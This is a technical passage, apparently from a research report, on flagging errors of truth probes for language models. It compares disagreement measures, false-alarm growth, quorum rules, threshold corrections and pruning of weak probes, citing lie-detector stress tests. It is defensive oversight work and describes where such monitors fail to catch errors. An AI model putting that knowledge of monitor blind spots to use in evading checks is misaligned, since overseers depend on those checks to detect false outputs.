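Sign disagreement flags the first and third pairs, while a probability gap above 0.3 flags the second and third. Hsu and Calmon use an example much like the first pair to argue that counting verdicts exaggerates disagreement. The criticism is fair when the goal is to describe how far apart the models are. But if the reference gives a false statement 0.52, its verdict is wrong, and a gap threshold of 0.3 would miss the conflict.

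The second pair has the opposite problem because both candidates classify the statement as true. If it is false, both are wrong, so a flag cannot mean that the truth-tracking candidate has corrected the reference's verdict. The flag can still be useful, because a well-calibrated rival at 0.60 implies a 40 percent chance that the statement is false, while the reference implies only 3 percent.

Log-odds rank the fourth pair above the second. This is partly reasonable because 0.999 implies one error in a thousand and 0.95 implies one in twenty. But an overseer with 70 calibration labels cannot tell those two rates apart. Even if 30 of the labels fell at the top of a candidate's range, and the real rate there was 95 percent, all 30 would be true 21 percent of the time. Anyone using the log-odds gap with so few labels should first cap the probabilities, for example at 0.02 and 0.98, which reduces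 the fourth pair's gap from 3.96 to 0.95.

The two information measures rank the four pairs in the same order as the probability gap does. They add little on true-or-false questions, and their values are harder to interpret. Hsu and Calmon warn that the capacity can look small even when the scores differ a lot, and the second pair's value of 1.13 is an example.

Another method measures disagreement without a fixed list of candidates. For each case, it starts from a trained model and adjusts the weights to push the model's probability for one label as high as possible, stopping when the model's average loss goes above a limit. It then does the same for the other label. This method found more disagreement than retraining 100 models from random starting points.

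The search would flag almost every statement if applied directly to linear probes. When a probe has more weights than there are training statements, its weights can be adjusted to give a new statement any probability without changing the outputs on the training statements, unless the new statement's activations are a weighted sum of theirs. The search would need a strict limit on the size of the weights, and the amount of disagreement would then depend mostly on that limit.

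### Why averaging hides a lone dissenter

With more than two candidates, the main choice is between measures that average over the group and measures that use its extremes. A measure that uses extremes gives a higher score to a group of ten in which one candidate strongly disagrees than to a group that splits evenly but mildly, while an average can rank them the other way.

| Measure | Nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | Five at 0.7, five at 0.3 |
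|---|---|---|
| Minority vote share | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Probability gap | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mean pairwise gap | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Rashomon Capacity | 1.44 | 1.09 |

In the first group, only 9 of the 45 pairs include the dissenter, so the mean pairwise gap is 9 × 0.8 / 45 = 0.16. In the second, 25 pairs have a gap of 0.4, so the mean is 0.22. The mean therefore ranks the mild split above the strong dissent, which is the reverse of the ranking by probability gap. If K − 1 candidates agree and the remaining one differs from them by g, the mean pairwise gap is 2g/K. With 100 candidates, a single dissent of 0.8 gives a mean of only 0.016.

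Responding less to a lone disagreement as candidates are added is a serious defect in a measure used to flag truth probes, because the one candidate that disagrees may be the one that tracks truth. The probability gap, sign disagreement and Rashomon Capacity respond to a single disagreeing candidate no matter how many candidates there are. They respond equally when that candidate is weak, so some overseers may prefer a quorum rule.

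Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose another measure based on an average. They criticise counting verdicts for throwing away the information in the probabilities. Their consistency score is

c = |p̄ − 0.5| − (average change in each model's output when the input is slightly perturbed)

A case goes to a person for review when its score, c, is low. The first term of c is the ensemble margin, the distance of the average probability from 0.5. Tests of the score used sets of fine-tuned language models, including BERT models that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. About 40 percent of the wrong answers went unreviewed with one model, about 25 percent with three, and about 15 percent with all 100.

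The improvement is encouraging, but the ensemble margin cannot replace a measure of disagreement. Nine candidates at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average 0.82, which gives a margin of 0.32 from 0.5, the same as if all ten had output 0.82. The second term would not help with linear probes. How much a random perturbation of fixed size affects a linear probe depends only on the probe's current output and the overall size of its weights, so the term adds no information about the statement beyond that output.

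### Selective ensembles

The measures so far leave open how much disagreement is too much. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, answer this with a statistical test. They train n models with the same procedure, changing only the random seed or leaving out one training example, and let the models vote. If n_A of n votes go to the more popular of two labels, the p-value is

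p = 2 × Σ C(n, k) 0.5ⁿ, for k from n_A to n

The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each vote were a fair coin toss, so an exact tie gives a p-value of 1. If p is at or below a chosen level α, the ensemble returns the label with the most votes. Otherwise it abstains, which an overseer can treat as a flag.

For any input, the method guarantees that a selective ensemble has a probability of at most α of giving an answer different from the label that most models trained with the same procedure would give. Black and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets with α set to 0.05. The table shows the abstention rates when the models differed by random seed. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows the approximate share of the ordinary ensemble's errors that occurred on inputs where the selective ensemble abstained.

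| Dataset | 5 models | 10 models | 20 models | Errors covered, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 100% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 48% |
| Adult (income) | 100% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 13% |
| Seizure | 100% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 44% |
| Warfarin dosing | 100% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 7% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 100% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 10% |
| Fashion MNIST | 100% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 34% |
| Colorectal histology | 100% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 25% |

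The method achieved the consistency it was designed for. Two selective ensembles never gave opposite answers on any test point, whereas single models disagreed on 4 to 57 percent of points, depending on the dataset. But on five of the seven datasets, at least 65 percent of the ensemble's errors were on points where it didn't abstain. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, since income and credit records don't fully determine the outcome, but they show that models trained the same way agree on many wrong answers.

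### Applying the vote test to probes

The first difficulty with using this test on truth probes is that there are few candidates. Even a unanimous vote of five probes has a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625, so at the 0.05 level a five-probe ensemble always abstains, as the table shows. A unanimous vote of six has a p-value of 0.031, which is low enough for the ensemble to give an answer.

With the eight candidates of the worked example, the vote test gives a p-value of 0.008 when all agree and 0.070 when they split seven to one. At the 0.05 level, the ensemble therefore abstains whenever any candidate disagrees with the others. This is the same rule as sign disagreement, and the test's guarantee adds nothing to the flag.

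The problem of the lone dissenter returns with larger sets. The test accepts a split of eight to one among nine candidates, and 15 to 5 among 20. An overseer who kept finding more candidates would ignore larger and larger minorities, even if one of them contained the truth-tracking candidate.

The guarantee doesn't apply to these candidates, because they are not random draws from one training procedure. In Roger's enumeration, for example, each probe depended on the ones before it. The overseer may also have discarded some candidates and taken others from different layers. So there is no larger population whose majority verdict the vote could estimate. Near-copies make the problem worse, because eight copies of one probe would count as eight independent votes.

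The test could still be useful for checking whether an individual candidate's verdict is stable. The overseer would refit one candidate ten times on resampled training statements and apply the test to those ten votes. If they split seven to three, the candidate has no settled verdict on that statement, and its disagreement with the reference may be noise from fitting. The ten refits do come from one procedure, so the guarantee holds for them with respect to resampling from that set of training statements. Linear probes take little compute to refit, so this is practical. The check would filter out unstable verdicts before the overseer compares candidates, but that comparison still needs its own measure.

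### Where conflicts fall

Whether to count verdicts or use probabilities depends partly on how often confident candidates contradict each other. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied a closely related conflict in *Cognitive Dissonance*, between a linear probe and the model's own written answer. They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on questions from BoolQ (general yes-no questions), SciQ (science exams) and CREAK (factual claims written by crowd workers). For each question, they compared the probability from a probe trained on labelled data with the probability the model gave to its answer.

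On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the model disagreed mostly when one or both were uncertain, and they rarely contradicted each other with confidence. The probe was wrong and the model right almost as often as the reverse. On CREAK, the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong in a significant number of cases, but the probe also made many errors.

| | Direct answer, GPT2-XL | Probe, GPT2-XL | Direct answer, GPT-J | Probe, GPT-J |
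|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The CREAK result may depend heavily on the prompt. The models' direct answers on CREAK were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues, who used a single prompt template, think a better one would likely change the pattern substantially. The other two datasets are a more reliable guide. If candidate probes behave the same way, most flags from plain sign disagreement will involve an output close to 0.5.

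Those flags would be useful, since a calibrated reference is wrong on 48 percent of the statements it scores 0.52. But the overseer could find the same statements from the reference's scores alone. A disagreement measure is worth computing only if it flags errors that the reference's own uncertainty does not reveal.

### Votes against graded scores

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, made that comparison for small language models. A model answered thousands of multiple-choice questions and then read each question a second time under changed conditions. In one version, the answer options were in a different order. In another, the second reading came from a copy of the model with its weights rounded to fewer bits. Khan and T scored the disagreement between the two readings in several ways and measured how well each score picked out wrong answers. These are the AUROCs when the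 options changed order:

| Score | 0.6-billion-parameter model | 1.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first answer, no second reading | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Whether the answer changed | 0.657 | 0.705 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.650 | 0.797 |
| Probability that the second reading gives to the first answer being wrong | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The last score was the best in both models. Checking only whether the answer changed did worse than the entropy of the first answer, which needs no second reading. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also counts differences over options that neither reading chose. This cannot happen with true and false, so part of the divergence's weakness may be specific to multiple choice.

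Rounded copies were much less helpful. In the smaller model, the best disagreement score based on them had an AUROC of 0.684, almost the same as entropy's 0.682. Its rank correlation with entropy was 0.83, compared with 0.47 for the score based on reordered options. A second score seems to help when it flags different cases from the first, which is a reason to value candidates that are unlike the reference.

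The most severe rounding, to 3 bits, produced a copy that answered at chance level. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original had an AUROC of 0.410, so greater disagreement meant the original was more likely to be right. Khan and T explain that a nearly random copy disagrees most with confident answers. The same would happen with a calibrated weak probe so uninformative that it gives every statement 0.5. Its probability gap would be 0.10 from a reference at 0.60 and 0.49 from a reference at 0.99, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag the statements on which the reference is most reliable.

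The score that did best avoids this problem, and it adapts easily to probes. For each statement, take the reference's verdict and find the highest probability that any rival gives to the opposite one. Call this the opposing probability:

O = the largest (1 − pₖ) among the rivals if the reference says true, or the largest pₖ if it says false

A rival stuck at 0.5 contributes 0.5 to O whether the reference is at 0.60 or 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, O is the same rule as sign disagreement, and a higher threshold requires a more confident contradiction. Unlike the dead zone, O doesn't require the reference to be confident too. In the earlier example, with the reference at 0.55 and the truth-tracking candidate at 0.02, O is 0.98.

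*DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) provides further evidence that vote counts leave out useful information. Five copies of a language model, each with different instructions on how to reason, answered 2,750 questions. Vote counts, which treat every three-to-two split alike, predicted whether the majority was right with an average AUROC of 0.770. Adding features of the disagreement, such as the strength of the minority's arguments, raised this to 0.802. Probes produce no arguments, however, and a version that used only distances between numerical representations of the copies' reasoning reached 0.773, hardly better than votes. Both versions also needed labelled questions to learn how to weight each feature.

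### Which measure suits which aim

Sign disagreement is the right choice for an overseer who most wants to catch every error that the truth-tracking candidate could expose, because any stricter rule misses some of them. If sign disagreement produces more flags than reviewers can handle, they can start with those that have the highest opposing probability, which are the most confident contradictions.

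If there are too many flags to review, the natural next step is to raise the threshold on the opposing probability. This relies on calibrated probabilities, which also help keep weak candidates from causing flags. The rescaled rival from the previous section outputs only 0.70 and 0.30, so it could never cause a flag at a threshold of 0.75. Neither could a truth-tracking candidate that gives its answer a probability of only 70 percent. This score has worked with language models, but none of the studies above tested it on truth probes, so it is worth trying first and comparing with sign disagreement on trusted labels.

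The probability gap is useful for finding overconfidence, such as when one probe outputs 0.97 and another outputs 0.60. It is best limited to strong candidates because weak ones distort it. The log-odds gap makes sense when the share of true statements varies between batches and there are enough labels to calibrate extreme probabilities.

Minority vote share suits interchangeable voters, such as refits of the same probe. The mean pairwise gap is better for comparing batches of statements than for flagging single ones. A rise from one month to the next would show that the candidates were disagreeing more. Rashomon Capacity is worth the extra work when there are more than two possible verdicts, such as true, false and undetermined, because a single gap can't then describe the spread.

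## How false alarms grow with the number of candidates

Each rival probe added to the set gives the overseer another chance to catch an error in the reference probe, but the rival's own errors add false alarms. Two or three good candidates add few false alarms, but twenty can add more than the reviewers can check.

### The rate for sign disagreement

Take a statement that the reference answers correctly. A rival contradicts it exactly when the rival is wrong, so under sign disagreement the statement escapes a flag only if every rival is right. If each of the K − 1 rivals errs independently on a share e of such statements, then

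false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − e)^(K−1)

The table uses rivals that err on 5 percent of statements and a reference that is wrong on 50 of every 1,000.

| Candidates, including the reference | False-alarm rate | Flags per 1,000 statements | Justified share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 95 | 50% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 226 | 22% |
| 10 | 37.0% | 401 | 12% |
| 20 | 62.3% | 642 | 8% |
| 1,024 | nearly 100% | 1,000 | 5% |

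With five candidates, 18.5 percent of the 950 correct answers get a flag, which makes 176 false alarms. Nearly all of the 50 errors get one too, so about 50 of the 226 flags, or 22 percent, are justified. With twenty candidates, there are 592 false alarms, and the justified share falls to 8 percent. If answers were flagged at random, about 5 percent of the flags would be justified.

In this calculation, one rival catches 47.5 of the 50 errors on average and two catch 49.9, so further rivals add almost nothing except false alarms. More than two may still be worth keeping because, unlike in the calculation, real candidates share errors and the overseer doesn't know which of them tracks truth.

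When the rivals have different error rates, the overseer multiplies their chances of being right and subtracts the product from 1 to get the false-alarm rate. The worked example has four strong rivals and three weak ones, so the rate is 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.7³, or 72 percent. With only the four strong rivals it would be 18.5 percent, so the overseer may want to remove weak candidates first.

The overseer can also count the flags on the 2,000 unlabelled statements without labelling any of them. Every flag is either a caught error or a false alarm, so if the reference is wrong on about 100 of those statements, at most about 100 flags are caught errors and the rest are false alarms.

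### When candidates share errors

Real probes are unlikely to err independently. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gives the limits that apply to any set of alarms, however they depend on one another. For a set of rivals with false-alarm rates e₁, e₂ and so on, they are

largest single eᵢ ≤ combined false-alarm rate ≤ sum of all eᵢ

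The rate is at the lower limit when the other rivals misclassify only statements that the worst rival also misclassifies. It reaches the upper limit when no two rivals misclassify the same statement. For 19 rivals at 5 percent each, the limits are 5 and 95 percent, so the 62.3 percent in the table is only one possibility. Each eᵢ is the rival's error rate on statements that the reference classifies correctly. Errors that a rival shares with the reference cause no false alarms, but they don't help catch the reference's errors either.

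Near-copies lower the false-alarm rate. If twenty candidates consist of four distinct probes with five copies of each, the reference's copies always agree with it, and the other fifteen candidates disagree with it in blocks of five. The set therefore has the same false-alarm rate as four distinct candidates, which is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent. Roger's 20 orthogonal probes may partly duplicate one another in this way.

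Partial overlap in the rivals' errors reduces false alarms less than one might expect. Suppose all the rivals get the same 2.5 percent of statements wrong, which accounts for half of each rival's errors, and the other half are independent. With twenty candidates, the false-alarm rate is still 40 percent.

The following measurements show how far real classifiers can be from independence, though none used truth probes. In *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026), two automatic evaluators checked language-model replies for a behaviour that 495 of them did not show. One evaluator wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of those 495 replies, and 25.3 percent were wrongly flagged by at least one of the two. No reply was wrongly flagged by both, so the combined rate was the sum of the separate rates, which is the highest it can be.

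The errors of language models that act as judges usually overlap much more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. If the models' errors had been independent, all nine would have been right on about 3 percent of the pairs. All nine were actually right on 29 percent and wrong on 5.1 percent.

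Kohli's counts can be used to calculate how a disagreement flag would have performed. Take the most accurate judge as the reference, and suppose the flag is raised whenever any of the eight rivals disagrees with it. The reference was right on 718 pairs, and all eight rivals agreed with it on 290 of those, so the false-alarm rate would have been 60 percent. It would have been 96 percent if the judges' errors had been independent. The overlap in errors would also have caused misses, because all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on 29 pairs, about a tenth of the reference's 282 errors. The flag would have been raised on 681 pairs, and the reference was wrong on 37 percent of them. It was wrong on 28 percent of all pairs, so the flag would have been modestly better than picking pairs at random.

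Researchers often summarise such overlap as an effective number of independent judges. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges built from open-weight models were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Three judges that were more accurate and came from three different companies were equivalent to only 1.4, because their few errors were so often the same.

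Putting the effective number into the growth formula would be a mistake, because it would lead an overseer to expect too few flags. The effective number describes how much averaging the votes reduces their variance. Hossain and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, and it doesn't predict false alarms either. In Kohli's data, 2.2 independent judges of average accuracy would all have been right on 42 percent of the pairs, but the nine real judges were all right on only 29 percent.

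### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Even if each rival contradicts the reference on only a small share of statements, the rivals together can contradict it on most statements. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines discrepancy as the largest share of cases on which any single rival contradicts the reference, and ambiguity as the share on which at least one rival does. Ambiguity therefore equals the share of statements that sign disagreement flags.

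A small example from the paper shows how much the two can differ. It has 100 points in four groups of 25, arranged so that no linear classifier can get all four groups right. Four linear classifiers tie for the best accuracy, 75 percent.

| Group of 25 points | Right answer | Classifier a | Classifier b | Classifier c | Classifier d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
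| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

Each of the four classifiers is wrong on a different 25 of the 100 points, so any two of them differ on 50 points and discrepancy is 50 percent. Ambiguity is 100 percent, because every point has one classifier that gets it wrong and others that get it right. With classifier a as the reference, each of the other three classifiers errs on a third of the 75 points that a gets right. These thirds don't overlap, so the false-alarm rate reaches its upper limit, the sum of the three rates, which is 100 percent.

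Marx and colleagues measured both quantities on records used to predict whether people in the United States would be arrested again. Their reference was the most accurate linear classifier they could find, which was wrong on 32.7 percent of the training cases. They counted every linear classifier with an error rate at most one percentage point higher as a rival. One rival's predictions differed from the reference's for 17 percent of people, and for 44 percent of people at least one rival's prediction differed. Across eight such datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent.

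The method used to find rivals matters more than their number. The 44 percent comes from an exhaustive search that looks, for each person, for the most accurate classifier that reverses that person's prediction. Marx and colleagues also tried a more ordinary method, fitting 1,100 classifiers with different penalties on their weights. On the same data, this gave an ambiguity of only 10 percent and a discrepancy of 7 percent. Most of the 1,100 must have been near-copies, because that many independent classifiers would have disagreed on nearly every case. Marx and colleagues warn against using a pool like this to certify that there are no conflicts. An overseer whose twenty probes rarely disagree should be equally careful, since the probes may also be near-copies.

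*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) shows that the share of cases on which two classifiers differ can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Accuracy therefore limits discrepancy, but it doesn't limit ambiguity in the same way when there are many rivals. In the same paper, sets of ordinary neural networks contested 2 to 5 percent of cases on three datasets about income, credit and housing loans. Sets of networks with a different output layer, designed to express uncertainty, contested 10 to 14 percent with about the same accuracy.

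### Why the largest gap grows too

False alarms also grow with the number of candidates when the flag measures probabilities instead of verdicts. The probability gap depends on the two most extreme candidates, which tend to be further apart in a larger group even when the candidates differ only by noise. If each candidate's score is the same true value plus independent normal noise, the expected distance between the highest and lowest scores is as follows.

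| Candidates | Expected range, in standard deviations of the noise | Typical probability gap in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 0.44 |

The last column assumes a statement whose true score is 0 (a probability of 0.5) and noise in the score with a standard deviation of 0.5. With two candidates, a threshold of 0.3 would seldom flag such a statement, but with ten, noise alone typically produces a gap larger than 0.3. A threshold that worked for a small set will therefore raise too many false alarms when the overseer finds more candidates.

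The opposing probability grows in the same way as candidates are added, because it uses the most extreme rival. The mean pairwise gap doesn't grow, because the expected distance between two randomly chosen candidates is 1.13 standard deviations however many there are. But the mean is also the measure that weakens the signal when only one candidate disagrees with the rest.

### Stricter thresholds

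The classic remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate equally among the rivals. With nine rivals and a permitted total of 5 percent, each rival's threshold is set so that it raises a false alarm on at most 0.56 percent of the statements that the reference answers correctly. The overall false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates, so the correction works whether or not the rivals' errors are independent. The Šidák correction allows each rival slightly more, 1 − 0.95^(1/9) or 0.57 percent, but it assumes independent errors. Both corrections need graded outputs, because a true-or-false verdict has no threshold to raise.

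Leong's experiments show why the correction matters when comparing sets of different sizes. Leong attacked a safety classifier with prompts altered to evade it and used other classifiers as alarms. Each alarm had a threshold that 5 percent of clean prompts crossed. The best single alarm caught 46 of the 49 harmful prompts that the attacked classifier scored as safe, and the best pair caught 48. Using all three also caught 48, but raised the upper limit on the false alarm rate from 10 to 15 percent. Leong did not tighten the thresholds when adding alarms, and notes that the reported gains are therefore an upper bound.

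Bonferroni is hard to apply to truth probes because labels are scarce. An overseer with 80 trusted labels can't measure a false-alarm rate of 0.56 percent, because one false alarm in 80 is already 1.25 percent. The overseer could instead use the 2,000 unlabelled statements, setting each rival's threshold so that the rival crosses it on at most 10 of them. The rival's false-alarm rate would then be below 0.56 percent, even if all ten were false alarms. But the reference is wrong on about 100 of those statements, and the cap would let the truth-tracking candidate expose at most ten of these errors.

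The alternative is to combine the rivals first and then set one threshold. The overseer computes the opposing probability for each statement, which is the maximum over all the rivals, and sets the threshold at the value this maximum exceeds on 5 percent of correctly answered statements. The overseer then has to estimate only one rate, and a rate of 5 percent is far easier to measure than one of 0.56 percent. The later discussion of thresholds explains how to set this one with few labels.

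A larger set still needs a higher threshold, but the threshold rises slowly. The next table assumes that when the reference is right, the rivals' scores against its verdict are independent and normally distributed. It also assumes that when the reference is wrong, the truth-tracking rival's score is on average 3 standard deviations higher.

| Independent rivals | Threshold for 5 percent false alarms, in standard deviations | Chance that the truth-tracking rival crosses it |
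|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 91% |
| 4 | 2.23 | 78% |
| 9 | 2.53 | 68% |
| 19 | 2.78 | 59% |
| 1,023 | 3.89 | 19% |

Going from 9 to 19 rivals lowers the chance of catching an error by 9 percentage points, which may be acceptable if the truth-tracking candidate is among the ten new ones. Going to a thousand rivals would be harder to justify. These figures assume that scores follow a normal curve. Real probes may have more extreme scores than the curve predicts, which would make the thresholds rise faster.

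Bonferroni would give nearly the same thresholds if the rivals were independent, but it gives higher ones when some are copies. For the twenty candidates that are really four, a threshold on the maximum adjusts for the three distinct rivals and is 2.12 standard deviations. The truth-tracking rival crosses it 81 percent of the time. Bonferroni corrects for all 19 rivals, which raises the threshold to 2.79 and lowers that chance to 58 percent.

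### Grouping near-copies

Grouping near-copies makes the number of candidates meaningful again. For every pair of candidates, the overseer counts the unlabelled statements on which their verdicts differ, and groups candidates only if every pair in the group differs on less than, say, 2 percent of statements. Two candidates that each err independently on 5 percent of statements differ on 9.5 percent, so a 2 percent limit separates near-copies from candidates that agree only because both are accurate. The overseer can then keep one candidate from each group or average the group's scores. Averaging is fairly safe because the group's members nearly always agree.

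Candidates' answers are a better guide to how independent they are than where they came from. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 configurations of language-model judges to check product descriptions, reports higher error correlations within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34). But the correlation between families was high enough that the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues expected judges from the same family to share more errors, but found this on one dataset and the opposite on another. Likewise, whether two probes come from the same layer may be a poor guide to whether they are near-copies.

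Candidates can agree on every statement in the pool and still disagree on other statements. If the pool had contained only ally turns, the two probes in Jayabahu's game would have formed one group, and keeping only one of them would have hidden their conflict on rival turns. The unlabelled pool should therefore include the kinds of statements that the overseer most wants to check. It also helps to save the probes dropped from each group and run them on each new kind of statement, to see whether the group still agrees.

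Grouping removes duplicate votes without changing any candidate's answers. Editing the candidates until they agree would also reduce the flags, but it would remove the evidence of error too. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) took 25 good models, repeatedly found pairs that disagreed and corrected whichever model did worse on labelled cases. On four datasets, this shrank the average gap between the highest and lowest probability by 70 to 90 percent, but the distance between the models' combined predictions and the actual outcomes of similar cases fell by only 1 to 5 percent. They point out that models with a common bias don't disagree about it, so making them agree doesn't correct it.

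### Quorum rules

A quorum rule accepts that single rivals will err and waits for a second opinion. It comes from work on networks of sensors, where *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes it as the general form of voting: raise the alarm when at least m of n sensors do. Setting m to 1 gives sign disagreement. With n independent rivals that each err on a share e of the statements,

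false-alarm rate = Σ C(n, j) eʲ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from m to n

With nine rivals, each with a 5 percent error rate, requiring two dissenters instead of one cuts the false-alarm rate from 37.0 to 7.1 percent. In 1,000 statements, of which the reference gets 50 wrong, false alarms drop from 351 to 68. If the reference's errors are independent of the rivals', nearly all nine rivals contradict each of those 50 errors, so requiring two dissenters still catches practically all of them. The share of flags that mark real errors rises from 12 to 42 percent.

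The quorum has to grow with the number of candidates. With 19 rivals, a quorum of two still gives a false-alarm rate of 24.5 percent, and a quorum of three lowers it to 6.7 percent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) works through a larger case, a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each indicator and so matches five on average. The quorum is three times that average, yet the system still flags about 226 innocent people in a city of a million.

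A quorum that counts individual candidates may not reduce false alarms when some candidates are copies of one another. In the set of twenty that is really four groups of five copies, rivals dissent five at a time, so any quorum from two to five leaves the false-alarm rate at 14.3 percent. Requiring two of the three rival groups to dissent lowers the rate to 0.7 percent, but this assumes that different groups err independently. *VSCOUT* (2026), a method for spotting faults in industrial data, flags a case when two of four indicators fire. Two of the indicators tend to fire together, so the method starts from a rate calculated under independence and then checks it on data known to be normal.

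The serious drawback of a quorum arises when the reference's errors are systematic. Suppose the reference and eight of the nine other candidates track what a person would say, and only the ninth tracks truth. On a popular misconception, only the truth-tracking candidate can be expected to disagree with the reference. A quorum of two flags the statement only if at least one of the other eight also disagrees by chance. The last column of the table assumes that each of the eight does so independently on 5 percent of statements.

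| Dissenters required | False-alarm rate with nine independent rivals | Misconceptions flagged when one rival tracks truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6% |

Tests of published probes suggest that a set of candidates could realistically contain only one probe that tracks truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran eight probes for truth, lying or deception on three language models that were playing characters such as a flat-earther. The probes should have marked an answer as false if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. In three further tests, truth conflicted with how likely an answer was under the model, with what a character believed, or with a formatting instruction. Each of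 the eight probes failed at least one of these tests, while a new probe trained by von Klinski and colleagues passed all three. In a set of all nine, the other probes could outvote the new one on the statements where it was most needed. The paper did not measure how the probes vote as a group, so how often this would happen is unknown.

Radar engineers who look for ships from satellites face a similar trade-off and can settle it by calculation. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025) notes that requiring only one detection in ten looks raises the chance of finding a ship from 37 to 99 percent. It also multiplies a small false-alarm rate by about ten. The method therefore chooses the number of required detections that finds the most ships within a limit on false alarms. This works because every look at a ship has the same chance of detecting it. Candidate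 probes don't all have the same chance of dissenting, since on a misconception one may be nearly certain to dissent while the others almost never do.

Trusted labels can't settle the choice either, and may even mislead. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing a voting rule on a small trusted set, and on eight datasets of factual claims their procedure chose plain majority voting every time. An overseer who did the same with probes would probably choose a quorum. On statements that people can check, other candidates usually agree with the truth-tracking one, so the quorum appears to remove false alarms without losing correct flags. A low average correlation between the candidates' errors doesn't show that the quorum is reliable, because Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in one group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become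 less reliable.

It is safer to use a quorum to order the review queue than to decide what enters it. The overseer can group near-identical candidates, set one threshold on the opposing probability, and have reviewers start with statements on which several groups dissent. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the lone dissents. If one candidate is right in many of its lone dissents, its dissents deserve review even when no other candidate agrees.

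## Whether to remove weak or spurious candidates first

The most direct way to cut false alarms is to remove the rivals that cause them. Whether that is safe depends on why a rival disagrees with the reference. A weak candidate's disagreements are mostly noise, and it can be identified quickly with labels. A spurious candidate may be right on every statement a person can check and wrong only on statements they can't, so it may never be identified this way.

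### What weak candidates cost

In the worked example, removing the three weak candidates cuts the false-alarm rate from 72.1 to 18.5 percent, or from about 1,370 false alarms to about 350. This saves about 1,000 reviews, and the four strong rivals still contradict the reference on practically all of its 100 errors.

This assumes that the strong rivals err independently of the reference. If they always agreed with the reference, only the weak candidates could contradict it, and removing them would leave all 100 errors unflagged. Keeping them would catch 97 of the errors but also raise 1,248 false alarms. Reviewing the same number of statements at random would catch 67. So the weak candidates help in this case, but only if many statements are reviewed.

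The overseer can tell which case is closer by counting conflicts on the unlabelled statements. A strong rival with independent errors contradicts the reference on 9.5 percent of them, while a near-copy contradicts it on almost none.

### Pruning by a pass mark

The simplest pruning rule keeps a candidate only if it matches a set number of trusted labels. For a candidate that is right on a share a of statements, with n labels and a pass mark of c,

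P(dropped) = Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to c − 1

The table compares a small test with the one in the worked example, which has 50 labels for pruning.

| Candidate is right on | Dropped with 20 labels, pass mark 16 | Dropped with 50 labels, pass mark 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent of statements | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 90 percent | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| 80 percent | 37% | 69% |
| 70 percent | 76% | 98.2% |
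| 60 percent | 94.9% | over 99.9% |

With 20 labels, the test separates candidates at 90 percent from those at 60 percent fairly well, since a candidate at 60 percent passes only 5.1 percent of the time. But a candidate at 70 percent passes about a quarter of the time. With 50 labels, each weak candidate in the worked example passes in only 1.8 percent of draws, and the test sorts all eight candidates correctly about 94 percent of the time.

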